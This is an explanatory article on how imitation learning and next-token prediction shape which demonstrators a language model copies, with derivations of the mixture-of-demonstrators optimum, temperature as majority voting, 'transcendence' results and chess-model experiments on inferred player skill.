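# How training on human demonstrations determines which behaviours an AI model copies

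## What it means for a model to copy a demonstration

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recorded examples of how others acted. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude get much of their ability this way. Before they are trained to hold a conversation, they spend weeks or months learning to predict text, most of it written by people, who differ greatly in what they know and how they write. The text includes textbooks, court rulings, fan fiction, spam and quarrels between strangers, and a model trained on all of it still has to answer a question in some particular way. How the imitation works determines which behaviours the model copies and whether expert or respected writers influence it more than others do.

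A demonstration is a recorded example of behaviour, such as a text, a chess game or the movements of a robot arm under a person's control. The demonstrator is whoever produced it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the more common word "expert", but in practice the word applies to anyone who supplies the data. The survey reviews several methods for coping with experts who perform badly.

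### Learning to steer

In 2016 a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights, to steer a car. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team mounted cameras behind the windscreen and recorded video together with the human driver's steering. They asked drivers to stay attentive but otherwise drive as usual, and by late March they had about 72 hours of recordings. Each training example paired one video frame with the driver's steering at that moment. The network produced a steering command from the frame, and the training procedure adjusted the weights to bring that command closer to the driver's.

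Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the model, choose a loss function (a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the demonstrated actions), and adjust the model until the loss is small. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN system steered a car with a trained network in 1989. Sensors and networks have grown since then, but the central method has not changed, according to *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of cloned driving.

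The NVIDIA network's training included no measure of good driving. If a driver cut corners, training treated cutting corners as correct for those frames. What the network copied depended heavily on which frames the team chose. The team discarded lane changes and turns because they wanted a network that kept to its lane. They also raised the share of curves, since most road is straight and the raw recordings would have biased the network towards driving straight ahead.

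A person who drives well stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of good drivers contain few examples of returning to it. A network trained only on these recordings makes a small error, reaches a position the demonstrations do not cover, makes a larger error and drifts off the road. In this respect, a driver who wanders a little and recovers provides better data than a flawless one. To supply the missing examples, Bojarski and colleagues used side cameras and altered images to show the car off-centre, and labelled each image with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that corrective situations are still rare in recordings of expert drivers.

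### The same idea applied to text

Language models learn by next-token prediction, where a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out that this is a special case of behavioural cloning. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Once chosen, the token joins the text and becomes part of the next situation. The probability that a model gives to a whole passage is then a product of single steps:

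$$P(a_1,\dots,a_H \mid x)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}P(a_h \mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{h-1})$$

Here $x$ is the text that the model starts from and $a_1$ to $a_H$ are the tokens that follow. Training adjusts the weights to make real passages as probable as possible, in practice by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities at each step. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the loss (the negative natural logarithm of 0.5), and if it gave the token a probability of 0.01, the step adds 4.6. As with the steering, the formula has no term for whether the text is true or whether its author is worth listening to.

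The NVIDIA network produced a single steering value for each frame, whereas a language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure draws one of them. When a setting called temperature is low, this procedure nearly always picks the most probable token. A phrasing with a probability of 30 per cent may therefore almost never appear if the alternative has 70 per cent, even if the model has learned it well.

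The other difference is how much the data reveals about the person who produced it. The NVIDIA cameras pointed at the road and recorded very little about the driver, whereas a few lines of a forum post reveal a lot about the writer. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting how a web discussion continues requires simulating the people in it, including their goals and writing styles. They use the term "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate. For example, a writer who has spelled "definitely" with an "a" is more likely to misspell other words, and a model has to take that into account to predict the rest of the post well.

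### What each stage of training does

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, and it produces a base model. One of the best-documented examples is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. Even at this scale, the developers choose what the model copies, much as the NVIDIA team did with its curves. The Olmo team removed duplicate documents and repeated higher-quality text more often, so the proportions of the training mix differed from those of the web it came from.

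*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, illustrates how a base model treats an instruction as more text to continue. Given "Write a recipe for lentil soup", the model may well add another task, as if the prompt came from a list of homework. It has learned from many recipes, but nothing in the prompt makes a recipe the most likely continuation.

At this point, many developers now add a stage called midtraining, which is further training on a smaller and more selective mix (100 billion tokens for Olmo 3). Leading models generally include such a stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), though their developers have published little about how they build it.

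Next, in fine-tuning, the model trains on a smaller set of demonstrations, typically requests paired with good answers. The learning method is the same, and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both pretraining and fine-tuning as relying mainly on imitation. The demonstrator changes from anyone whose text reached the pretraining set to whoever wrote the example answers. Often that is no longer a person. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* describes fine-tuning data as mostly synthetic, meaning that software, usually another language model, generated it, so a new model copies people partly through the output of other models.

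In reward training, also called reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, even if nobody has demonstrated them. In the version that uses human feedback, people compare answers, a separate model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the scores. For mathematics and computer code, developers can often check the result automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a distinct technique for tasks that require factual correctness.

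Reward training still depends on imitation for its starting point. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the technique, calls it "a sculptor, not a source" because it reshapes attempts that a model already makes and cannot reinforce one that the model never makes. But a base model gives some probability to an enormous range of outputs, and each round of training can make attempts that were extremely improbable before likely enough to occur. Reward training can therefore move a model's behaviour far from what its demonstrators did.

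### Three meanings of "copying"

Suppose that a model's pretraining text included millions of forum posts full of spelling mistakes. The finished model can reproduce those mistakes, but whether it does depends on the context. If a user requests a post by somebody typing in a hurry, the model can write one with misspellings and dropped apostrophes, but it explains how to unblock a drain in clean prose. The base model from which it was made will probably misspell when it continues a thread in which everyone misspells, but it continues a page from a law journal without errors.

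"The model copies this behaviour" can mean that the model can produce it, produces it in a given context, or produces it by default. Write $p(b \mid c)$ for the probability of a behaviour $b$ in a context $c$. A model can produce the behaviour if $p(b \mid c)$ is high in at least one context, excluding contexts that contain the behaviour and ask the model to repeat it, since otherwise a model could "produce" nearly anything. Whether it produces the behaviour in a given context depends on $p(b \mid c)$ for that context alone. The default is the average of $p(b \mid c)$ over the contexts in which people ordinarily use the model, so it changes when the users change.

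The three can differ because the stages of training act on different contexts. Pretraining covers every sort of document, and a model lowers its loss by predicting misspellings where the author would misspell and correct spellings elsewhere. It therefore learns both how to spell correctly and when to do so. Fine-tuning and reward training then work mostly on conversations between a user and an assistant, and they make well-spelled answers more probable there. They need not remove the model's ability to write like a careless forum user. In the terms of Marks and colleagues, they refine one persona, the Assistant, and make it the default, while cues in the context can still elicit others.

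Other papers draw similar distinctions under different names. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) separates capabilities from propensities, which are a model's systematic tendencies to behave in certain ways. It argues that the two need different measurements because more of a capability always helps with a task, while a propensity such as caution can hurt by being too weak or too strong. *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) disputes the assumption that whatever is in the training data will appear correspondingly in the output. The forum example shows why that assumption is unsafe.

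Developers also have a reason to move the default away from what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, note that a faithful imitation of human behaviour would include its errors and variability, whereas the later stages of training aim at correct answers. The default can also be changed after training. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, fine-tuned finished assistants on 800 or 2,000 tweets, a tiny amount of text compared with the pretraining set, to adapt them to the language of social media.

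Much of the confusion about what models "pick up" from their data comes from treating evidence for one meaning of copying as evidence for another. If a model writes a conspiracy theory on request, that is no evidence that it would offer the theory to someone asking about the news. Nor is it evidence that a model learned nothing from the objectionable parts of its training text if its default output contains nothing objectionable.

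### Competence, status and source cues

A model might favour demonstrators for their competence, meaning how well they do the task, or for their status, meaning how much other people attend or defer to them. The two often go together, but a famous surgeon who writes a newspaper column on diet may know less about diet than an obscure dietitian with a blog.

A model in training is exposed to competence and status only through text. The text may contain source cues, which are features that indicate something about the author or origin, such as a name, a title before the name, the layout of a journal article, or a spelling mistake. Some cues mainly indicate competence, some mainly indicate status, and many, such as a professor's title, indicate both. An experiment that adds "Professor" to a sentence and finds a change in the model therefore doesn't by itself show which property was responsible.

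A model can also use a cue without favouring the source behind it. Next-token prediction trains a model to write like a professor after a professor's name and like a teenager after a teenager's, and a model that does this treats the two evenly. It would show favouritism only if it still preferred the professor's version when the cue was gone. Mathematically, what the training objective implies when demonstrators disagree depends largely on how often each of them appears and how well the context distinguishes them.

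Prestige bias is people's tendency to copy those whom others pay attention to or defer to. The word "bias" suggests a disposition in the learner, but a model could learn more from prestigious sources without being sensitive to prestige, solely because of how its training text is produced and selected. People quote and reprint high-status text, editors clean it up, and developers such as the Olmo team deliberately repeat text they rate as high quality.

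### Two questions about status

Two passages about the same bridge might give different opening years: 1931 in one that looks like an encyclopedia entry, and 1934 in a messy forum post.

A researcher can train a model on both passages and later ask it when the bridge opened, without mentioning any source. If the model answers 1931, it has internalised the encyclopedia's version, meaning it treats that version as true when answering later questions. This tests whether a model internalises more during training from sources that look expert or high-status.

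The researcher can instead take a finished model that was not trained on either passage, paste both into the prompt and ask the same question. The model's weights don't change. This tests whose claim a finished model follows in its answer.

The two tests can give different results. A model could learn both years in proportion to how often each appeared in training, yet give the encyclopedia's year whenever a prompt contains both, perhaps because reward training favoured answers that cite reputable sources. Or a model might learn more from polished text but repeat whatever a user pastes in, polished or not. A finding that "models trust experts" is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

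### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can predict what a model would do if it fitted its training data perfectly. Real models fit it imperfectly, and theory alone does not predict in which direction their behaviour will deviate.

Controlled training experiments come closest to establishing causes. In chess or robotics, researchers can measure each demonstrator's skill independently, and in experiments with invented facts, they decide which sources make each claim and how often. But these experiments are artificial, because the models are often small and the sources are tidier than anything on the web. Fine-tuning experiments are more realistic because they start from a pretrained model, but they show only how new demonstrations change that model, not how it acquired its existing habits.

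Studies of models trained on real web text address the case that matters most in practice. But status, accuracy, polish and repetition are correlated in that text, so a researcher who finds that a model echoes prestigious sources can rarely tell which of these caused it. Prompt experiments avoid this problem because researchers can change the name on a claim and leave every other word alone. These experiments require few enough resources to run on the newest models, but they show only whom a trained model believes. Research on social learning in people offers a useful comparison because it has studied deference to status for much longer, though a person choosing whom to watch is in a different position from a model whose developers have already chosen its text.

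## What the training objective says about whom a model copies

Pretraining and most fine-tuning minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the demonstrator did. If the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern, the behaviour that minimises this loss is a mixture of what all the demonstrators do, weighted by how much of the data each supplied.

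### Why the best predictor is a mixture

Take one context $x$, such as a question on a forum, and suppose that $k$ demonstrators answer it. Demonstrator $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the answers and gives answer $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. An answer picked at random from the data is then $y$ with probability

$$\bar f(y \mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

If the model gives each answer a probability $q(y \mid x)$, its expected loss in this context is

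$$L(q)=-\sum_y \bar f(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y \bar f \log \bar f$ splits the loss into two parts:

$$L(q)=-\sum_y \bar f \log \bar f \;+\; \sum_y \bar f \log\frac{\bar f}{q}$$

The first part, the entropy, measures how much the answers vary, and the model doesn't affect it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the mixture. It can't be negative, because $\log t \le t-1$ for any positive number $t$, with equality only at $t=1$. Setting $t=q/\bar f$ and summing gives $\sum_y \bar f \log (q/\bar f) \le \sum_y (q-\bar f) \le 0$, where the left side is the negative of the divergence. The loss therefore reaches its minimum only at $q=\bar f$.

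For a concrete case, suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B. Casual writers supply 60 per cent of the answers and choose B 30 per cent of the time. Experts supply the other 40 per cent and choose B 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction is

$$P(B)=0.6\times 0.3+0.4\times 0.9=0.54$$

A model that copied only the experts would give B a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.1. Because 46 per cent of the answers are A, its average loss would be 1.12, compared with 0.69 for a model that copied the mixture.

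A person's weight in the training objective depends on how much of their text is in the training data. Somebody who posts a thousand answers has a thousand times the weight of somebody who posts one. When the Olmo team repeated documents that they rated highly, they raised the weight of the people who wrote them.

The derivation does not depend on whether B is correct, so every number would stay the same if the experts were wrong and the casual writers right. Once the data are fixed, a demonstrator's competence or status can affect an ideal model only where it helps to predict the text.

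Ordinary imitation methods average over the decisions of all demonstrators, and researchers in robotics treat this as a defect. Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) point out in *VILD* that it is a problem when some of the demonstrators are amateurs. They add an explicit model of each demonstrator's expertise and estimate it during training. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) similarly gives each demonstrator a skill parameter.

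### How context identifies the author

The mixture above is for a context that reveals nothing about who is writing. Most contexts reveal something, and this changes the weights. If $w_i$ is demonstrator $i$'s share of the data as a whole, and $P(x \mid i)$ is how often that demonstrator produces the context $x$, then Bayes' rule gives the probability that $i$ is the author:

$$P(i \mid x)=\frac{w_i\,P(x \mid i)}{\sum_j w_j\,P(x \mid j)}$$

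The best prediction is still a mixture, with $P(i \mid x)$ in place of $w_i$.

In the example, suppose that 80 per cent of experts open their answers formally, while only 10 per cent of casual writers do. Out of 1,000 answers, experts write 400, of which 320 open formally. Casual writers write 600, of which 60 open formally. After a formal opening, the probability that the author is an expert is therefore 320/380, or 84 per cent, and

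$$P(B \mid \text{formal})=0.84\times 0.9+0.16\times 0.3\approx 0.81$$

The same calculation for casual openings, which 20 per cent of experts and 90 per cent of casual writers use, gives about 0.38.

| Opening | Answers out of 1,000 | Share written by experts | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 380 | 84% | 0.81 |
| Casual | 620 | 13% | 0.38 |
| Not shown | 1,000 | 40% | 0.54 |

(This assumes that the opening is related to the answer only through the type of writer.)

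The formal opening makes B more likely because the people who open formally also tend to choose B. If both groups opened formally equally often, the opening would not change the probability of B. Nor would it if both groups chose B equally often, even if the opening identified the experts perfectly. The average probability of B over all openings is still 0.54, so a model can respond strongly to a formal style without giving experts any extra weight overall.

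The same holds for cues of status. A professor's title should raise the probability of whatever professors tend to write, including their mistakes. If professors repeat an outdated claim more often than other people, an ideal model assigns that claim a higher probability after a professor's title.

Evidence about the writer accumulates quickly. The odds that the writer is an expert start at 2 to 3, and a formal opening multiplies them by 8 (0.8 divided by 0.1). A second, independent cue of the same strength raises the odds to 128 to 3 and $P(B)$ to 0.89. A type of writer who supplies one text in a thousand becomes the most likely author after four cues of this strength, with a probability of about 80 per cent. A group that supplies little of the data therefore has limited influence on the model's default behaviour, but the model can still imitate that group when the context points to it.

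*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this reasoning to explain how a model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. It treats each training document as the product of a hidden "concept", such as the typical layout of a short biography, and proves that with enough examples the best predictor identifies the right concept. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the right concept is sufficiently distinct from the others. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy domains to large language models.

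Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested how close trained networks come to this ideal. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences for which they could compute the exact Bayesian prediction. In one test, each sequence came from one of three families of sources, with no label to identify which one. After only four tokens, the four-layer networks' predictions were within about 0.005 bits of the exact calculation. When the structure of the source was hidden, two-layer networks did only about as well as a predictor that ignored the structure, and getting near the optimum took eight layers and more training. These results show that training can produce something close to Bayesian prediction. They don't show how close a large model comes to it on web text, because the largest network had 26 million weights and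 the sources used at most 64 symbols.

A model's inference about who wrote a text is also flawed when the model is continuing its own text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert, but without information about where the prize is, picks a box at random. It then treats its pick as the expert's and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true probability is one half.

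In the forum example, a model that starts with no opening will generate a formal one 38 per cent of the time. It then assigns B a probability of 0.81, just as it would if an expert had written the opening. This is the right way to produce a coherent document. But chance produced the formal tone, so it is not evidence that the answer came from somebody knowledgeable.

### Temperature as a vote

So far, the model has given each answer as often as its probability implies. Temperature changes this. In the standard formula, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, set out, the procedure that draws the outputs raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

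$$q_\tau(y \mid x)=\frac{q(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau=1$, B keeps its probability of 0.54. That probability rises to 0.58 at $\tau=0.5$ and 0.83 at $\tau=0.1$, and it approaches 1 as $\tau$ approaches zero. With a casual opening, B's initial probability is 0.38, so lowering $\tau$ towards zero makes the model nearly always produce A.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes low temperature as a majority vote among the demonstrators. Unlike in an ordinary vote, each demonstrator can split their vote between answers. In the example, casual writers are the majority and mostly choose A, so a count of each writer's favourite answer would give A. B wins because the experts choose it so consistently. A group that always gives the same answer can outvote a larger group whose answers vary, whether the smaller group's consistency comes from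 knowledge or habit.

Zhang and colleagues ask when a model can outperform each of its demonstrators, which they call transcendence. They assume unlimited data and a model that can fit anything. They also assume that all $k$ demonstrators label the same inputs equally often, and that each answer has a reward measuring how good it is. Let $R(f)$ be the average reward of a demonstrator or model $f$.

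Their Proposition 1 is that a pure imitator, drawing its answers at temperature 1, cannot beat its best demonstrator. Because its behaviour is the average of theirs, so is its reward, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

Proposition 2 shows that sampling at every sufficiently low temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always giving the most probable answer would. (Zhang and colleagues define temperature slightly differently from the formula above, but both definitions lead to the most probable answer as $\tau$ approaches zero.) Whether low-temperature sampling beats the best demonstrator therefore depends on how often the most popular answer is a good one.

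Proposition 3 covers a single demonstrator who knows the right answer but sometimes chooses at random. Suppose there are four options and the demonstrator chooses at random 40 per cent of the time. The right answer then has a probability of 0.7, and each wrong one has a probability of 0.1. At temperature 1 the model is right 70 per cent of the time, like the demonstrator, and near temperature zero it is almost always right.

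In Proposition 4, several specialists each know one field and guess in all the others. With five specialists and ten possible answers, a question in any field gets the right answer from one specialist and random guesses from four. The model therefore gives the right answer a probability of 0.28 and each wrong one 0.08. If the test covers the five fields equally, each specialist scores 28 per cent, and so does the model at temperature 1. At a temperature near zero, the model scores close to 100 per cent. The proposition requires the test to cover at least two fields, since a specialist tested only on their own field already has a perfect score.

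Zhang and colleagues' chess models supported part of this, and a later experiment tested it with facts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by simulated writers about an invented world. In one condition, each of 100 writers had only 20 per cent of the facts right. The model's most probable answers were right more than 80 per cent of the time, while its accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to the writers' own. The writers' errors were random substitutions, such as one country for another, so they were spread over many alternatives and the correct answer was usually still the most common.

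In longer answers, a model at low temperature favours the most common next token at each step, which can lead it away from the most common answer. Suppose that 40 per cent of writers, asked when a bridge opened, answer "In 1931". The other 60 per cent begin with "It opened in" and then split equally between 1932, 1933 and 1934. The most common answer is 1931, but at a low temperature the model begins with "It", because most writers do, and ends up with a year that only 20 per cent of them gave. Karan and Du prove more generally that low temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately, which is different from favouring the most probable complete answer.

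### When demonstrators share their errors

All of this depends on demonstrators making different errors. If 60 per cent of them share a misconception and 40 per cent know the truth, a model is right 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and almost never near temperature zero. Low-temperature sampling favours the most common answer, so it removes the minority's correct answer just as it removes random mistakes elsewhere.

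Even at temperature 1 and with shared errors, a model can also beat the best demonstrator if the demonstrators don't all answer the same questions equally often. Proposition 1 assumes that they do. Zhang and colleagues note that without this assumption, a Bayesian weighting of the demonstrators might be enough to beat the best one, but they leave the analysis to future work. Abreu and Zhang analyse this in a later paper and call it "skill selection".

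A lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 20 per cent of the time in the other's. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 55 per cent. If each writes half the text on each field, a model that purely imitates them also scores 55 per cent. But if each writes 90 per cent of the text on their own field, the model scores $0.9\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.2$, or 83 per cent. It needs no information about who is competent, because the expert in each field wrote most of the text it learned from.

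For two demonstrators $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that must hold for the model to beat both:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is how well $a$ answers question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ is the share of the text on $x$ that $a$ wrote. The condition requires each to tend to write more where they are better. It is necessary but not sufficient. If $a$ were better at everything and wrote most of the text on everything, the condition would hold, but the model would still do worse than $a$ because some of its answers would come from $b$.

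They also tested the idea on their invented world, which they divided into 5,000 areas of knowledge. With enough writers, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each writer knew only 1 per cent of the facts, and accuracy improved as the writers kept more strictly to their own areas. People on the real web don't always keep to theirs. The famous surgeon with a newspaper column on diet breaks this condition, because fame increases the amount of text the surgeon produces in a field where he or she has no special competence.

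### Limits of the ideal case

A real model cannot store everything in its data, and it leaves out more of some kinds of material than of others. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million weights recalled almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 30 per cent of the mix or less, but about 80 per cent of the facts when the share was 40 per cent. More training hardly helped. At a share of 20 per cent, a smaller model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

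Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Training lowers the loss fastest by using capacity where each unit of it improves prediction most. When biographies make up less than a certain share of the data, learning them improves prediction less than learning more detail about web text, so the model learns hardly any of them. This threshold is lower for larger models. The explanation also implies that removing some biographies at random can help the model learn the rest, because each one then appears more often, and the experiments confirmed this. So a model may learn nothing from a small but excellent source, even if it easily learns a few facts that everybody repeats.

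A learner also has a limited number of demonstrations, so it may be unable to match the demonstrator even when it can answer every question correctly. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) constructs an extreme case in which every question has two possible answers, both correct, so answering well requires no data. The demonstrator has an arbitrary preference for one answer to each question, and there are twice as many questions as demonstrations. The learner therefore cannot know the preference on at least half of the questions. Such a case exists for any number of demonstrations. The cross-entropy loss penalises a failure to copy these arbitrary preferences just as it penalises a failure to copy knowledge.

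In practice, most contexts occur only once. Zhang and colleagues found that most chess positions after about the sixteenth move were unique in a database of roughly a billion games, and a long passage of text is even less likely to recur. When a context has a single recorded continuation, the training loss is lowest if the model gives that continuation a probability of 1, whoever wrote it. A model learns a mixture only because it treats similar contexts alike, and the derivation does not specify which contexts it will treat as similar.

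Generalisation can even produce answers no demonstrator would have given. Abreu and colleagues asked a larger model questions that combined two facts from different writers' areas, so no single writer could have answered them. The model got 34 per cent right, and over 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step. A shortcut based on which words occur together got 20 per cent.

A network with limited capacity could develop a preference for experts if their writing follows general rules while mistakes are haphazard, because expert writing might then be easier to fit. But casual writing might be easier to fit instead, since it is often simpler and more repetitive. The mathematics of the ideal case doesn't settle which is easier, so answering the question takes training experiments.

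### Language models as models of their authors

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) uses the same reasoning to argue more broadly that current language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context. Andreas also argues that these representations then influence what the model writes, much as a person's intentions influence their writing. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues builds on this view.

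Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe all of them, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and doesn't state that author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. When the network generated articles, 31 per cent were consistent with type A, 33 per cent with type B and 36 per cent only with type O, close to the equal shares in the data. A simple classifier could predict the author's type from the network's internal activity at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, 89 per cent of its output was type A.

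Only part of this view follows from the mathematics. An ideal predictor's output must change with any feature of the context that separates authors who would continue the text differently. In this sense it must behave as if it had inferred the author, but it needn't contain a representation of the author. In the forum example, a table with two entries, 0.81 after a formal opening and 0.38 after a casual one, has exactly the same loss as a network that first infers the author. Feder and Urbanke similarly note of their own results that a match in loss does not establish that a network computes Bayesian probabilities internally.

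Tables soon become impractical, however, because twenty cues that can each be present or absent form over a million combinations. A network needs far less capacity if it summarises the cues in a few facts about the writer. This efficiency makes internal representations of authors likely in large models, but evidence for them has to come from looking inside networks. In one case that Andreas discusses, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings, and found a single unit that tracked, with 92 per cent accuracy, whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

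Mathematically, the hidden variable could be a website, a decade or a genre just as well as a person with beliefs, provided it predicted the text. Some text comes from automated processes with no intentions behind them. Andreas acknowledges this, and also that models often lose track of the author they are supposedly simulating. In one sample from the paper, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that she always made it for them as a child.

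If this view is roughly right, it makes little sense to ask what a base model as a whole believes. Andreas argues that a model trained on people who disagree should have beliefs only on behalf of the author it is currently imitating. In the bridge example from the previous section, an ideal base model would give 1931 after text that looks like an encyclopedia and 1934 after text that looks like the forum. If the context didn't indicate a source, the model at temperature 1 would give each year as often as the people likely to be writing in that context would. A base model that gave 1931 much more often than that would have a preference that the training objective alone does not explain.

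## Chess and robot experiments in which the demonstrators' skill is known

To test whether a real network departs from the ideal mixture, researchers need demonstrators whose skill they can measure independently. Online chess has millions of such players. Their ratings rise with wins and fall with losses, and on the widely used Elo scale a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64 per cent against them, counting a draw as half a win. Chess programs far stronger than any person can also grade individual moves. Robotics has fewer demonstrators and rougher measures of their skill, but robot experiments show what happens when an imitator's mistake leads to a situation that no demonstrator recorded.

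### Chess models that beat the players they copied

Zhang and colleagues tested their propositions about majority voting on games from the chess website Lichess, whose database held about a billion games. They trained three networks, each with 50 million weights, to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The training games came from players rated no higher than 1,000 for the first network, 1,300 for the second and 1,500 for the third. The records included the moves and the result but not the ratings. The networks were given no picture of the board and no programmed rules.

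Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three of its difficulty levels. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both performed at a rating of about 1,500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network capped at 1,500 did not exceed its cap.

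Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after the moves that the network capped at 1,000 would make. The average rose only from 37.8 per cent at a temperature of 1 to 40.0 per cent at 0.001, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 percentage points. This fits how weak players lose. They may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one serious mistake. A low temperature removes such mistakes if different players make different ones.

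The network capped at 1,500 gained nothing over its players, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because its data were less diverse. Players rated 1,000 may choose moves like 1,500 players who make random slips. The mistakes that separate 1,500 players from 2,000 players may instead come from misunderstandings that the weaker players share. To check this, the team measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The choices were most varied in the data capped at 1,000 and least varied in the data capped at 1,500. In a separate simulation with five artificial labellers, whose diversity the team could set directly, a simple model beat the best labeller when diversity was high and the temperature was low.

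The chess evidence for this explanation is weaker. It consists of three data sets, and common positions come mostly from openings and endgames, whereas many decisive blunders happen in the middlegame. Players' choices can also vary because a position has several good moves.

Another possibility is that networks of this kind can't play above a rating of about 1,500, whatever data they are trained on. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network of the same size on 16 million Lichess games with an average rating of 1,690. It scored 64 per cent against Stockfish's lowest level, which Karvonen puts at about 1,300, so it played at roughly 1,400. Ratings from different sources are not strictly comparable, and this network had far less data. Still, it played worse than its average demonstrator, so training on many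 varied players doesn't guarantee a model that outplays them.

### Reading a player's rating from the moves

Karvonen mainly wanted to know what such a network computes internally. Researchers can study this with a probe, a simple classifier they train on a network's internal activity to test whether it contains a particular piece of information. If the network estimates the players' strength, a probe should be able to recover that estimate.

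A probe that guessed White's rating from the network's activity between turns 25 and 35 was wrong by 150 points on average, compared with 215 points for a probe on an untrained network with random weights. Most of the players had ratings between 1,550 and 1,900, so any guess near the middle did fairly well. Karvonen therefore set a clearer task, telling players below 1,550 from players above 2,050. The probe got 90.5 per cent right with the trained network and 69.3 per cent with the untrained one. Some of the information is evidently available in the moves without training the network, but training added a lot.

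The network had received no information about ratings. But estimating the players' strength helps predict their next move, just as a formal opening helped predict an answer in the forum example.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen also changed the activity directly. He averaged it over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted its average over 2,000 games between weak players. The resulting list of numbers, a "skill vector", can raise or lower the network's estimate. Subtracting the vector during play cut the network's score against Stockfish's lowest level from 69.6 to 11.9 per cent. Adding it raised the score only to 72.3 per cent, perhaps because the network was already playing about as well as it could.

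Adding the vector helped much more when each game began with 20 random moves, raising the network's score from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like the work of very weak players, so the network predicts more weak play. The probe classified 99.4 per cent of these games as low-skill, which supports this. The network could play considerably better from these positions than it did by default, and its playing strength depended on what the earlier moves implied about the players' skill.

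### Telling a model how strong to be

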